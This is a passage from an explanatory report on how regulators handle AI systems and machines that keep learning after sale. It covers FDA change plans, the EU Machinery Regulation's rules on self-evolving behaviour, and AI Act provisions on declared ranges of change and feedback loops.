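If a new version detects 384 emergencies and cuts false alarms from ten a day to seven, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it detects only 372, the manufacturer must keep the old version, however few false alarms the new one raises. The software learns from recordings, so no patient is depending on the alarm when it makes mistakes while learning.

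The plan covers nothing else. If the retrained software turns out to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise or release that function under this plan, because the FDA has never reviewed it.

This arrangement fixes the procedure for changing the alarm threshold but lets the threshold itself change. The FDA allows this so that devices can keep improving while the agency retains reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. But a flaw in the test affects every later version. For example, if a useless update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the tests are independent. A sound protocol would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or make the test harder each time.

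### Machines that go on learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its preamble describes machines that perform defined tasks but can learn new actions, and cites a European Commission finding that existing law had gaps in covering such technology.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change a setting or rule in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times.

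A delivery robot could therefore learn a quicker route through corridors its manufacturer had included, or learn to brake earlier on a slippery floor, but not to brake later if that might make it hit somebody. This rule is much stricter than a limit on average harm, which can allow a robot to act at random for a whole episode. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that acting at random could not lead to a hazardous situation.

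The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires significant new protective measures must have the machine assessed again. It is unclear who would have to do this if the machine made the change itself.

If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as detecting people in a robot's path, an outside body must assess it. Legislators justify this by saying that such systems depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems, all of which might make harm more likely and more severe.

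However, the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes uncertainty about whether the term covers models that learn only before sale. The preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the outside assessment. A person detector whose developers froze it after training can't learn any more, which suggests that it is exempt. But its developers did not write the rule it uses to recognize people, so it is as opaque as a system that is still learning. Most AI systems in use are frozen, so the answer affects far more manufacturers than the term "self-evolving" suggests.

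### A range that the provider declares

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has its own rules for systems that continue to learn, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used as safety components of certain products, and systems used in eight listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. A refund agent or a video feed would normally fall outside these categories and could go on learning without any of the checks described here.

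A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before its provider sells it and again after any substantial modification. Without an exception, a system that learned every day might need a new assessment every day. Article 43 therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the first assessment and the technical documentation. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024) describes such a system as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

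CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. Retraining may change how the system performs for different demographic groups. To stay within the exemption, the provider might declare that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women will never differ by more than five percentage points, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements throughout that range.

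If the rates start out equal and the gap grows by one point a month, the system leaves its range in the sixth month. To detect this, the provider has to keep comparing new versions with the first assessment. If it compared each version only with the previous one, it would never find a difference of more than one point.

Such drift can reinforce itself. If the system ranks men slightly higher, more men get jobs, and the next round of training may use those hires as evidence that men are better suited to the work. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of these feedback loops as far as possible.

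CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that declares a wide range will seldom need a new assessment, but it has more to prove at the start. CERRE also finds it hard to distinguish routine updates from substantial modifications, and wants official guidelines to include lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

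### New dates and a separate path for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules on continued learning in Articles 15 and 43 are unchanged, but they will have little practical effect until those dates.

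The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act for its machine. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to be carried over include Article 15, which contains the rule on feedback loops, but not Article 43. Machine makers will therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's distinction between planned and unplanned modifications for changes made by learning.

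### Fixing a limit, a range or a procedure

| | Fixed before sale | Free to change afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot contact standards | The highest force and pressure for each body region | Speed and movement, as long as contact stays below the limits | In ISO 10218-2 since 2025 |
| FDA change plans | The planned changes and the tests they must pass | The software, each time a new version passes | In use |
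| Machinery Regulation | The limits of safety functions and the space for tasks and movement | Behaviour within that space that creates no hazard | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | The range of changes that the provider declared | Anything within that range | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

A fixed limit is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector needs only a measuring device and a number, but it is also the slowest to improve. General legal requirements can be slow too, because they depend on technical standards for their details. Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements partly because those standards were late.

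European law reduces this problem by keeping most numerical limits out of the legislation. The Machinery Regulation sets general safety requirements and leaves the details to voluntary standards. A manufacturer with better evidence than the standard can depart from an outdated limit, but it must itself document that its machine still meets the legal requirement. Many small companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

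Ranges and procedures let a product improve without waiting for a committee, but they depend on how much the manufacturer foresaw. They also apply to one product at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another company's system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's ward alarm after the operation, making it more sensitive for high-risk patients.

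The first company then updates its system under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. Suppose the ward system uses the sensitive alarm setting for anyone with an estimated risk above 20 percent, and the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimate from 22 to 18 percent. The patient now gets the less sensitive setting. The new estimate may well be right, but the second company chose and tested its cut-off using the old estimates, so the alarm may sound too late. The first company has followed its plan and the second has changed nothing, so it is unclear whether either has to test the two systems together.
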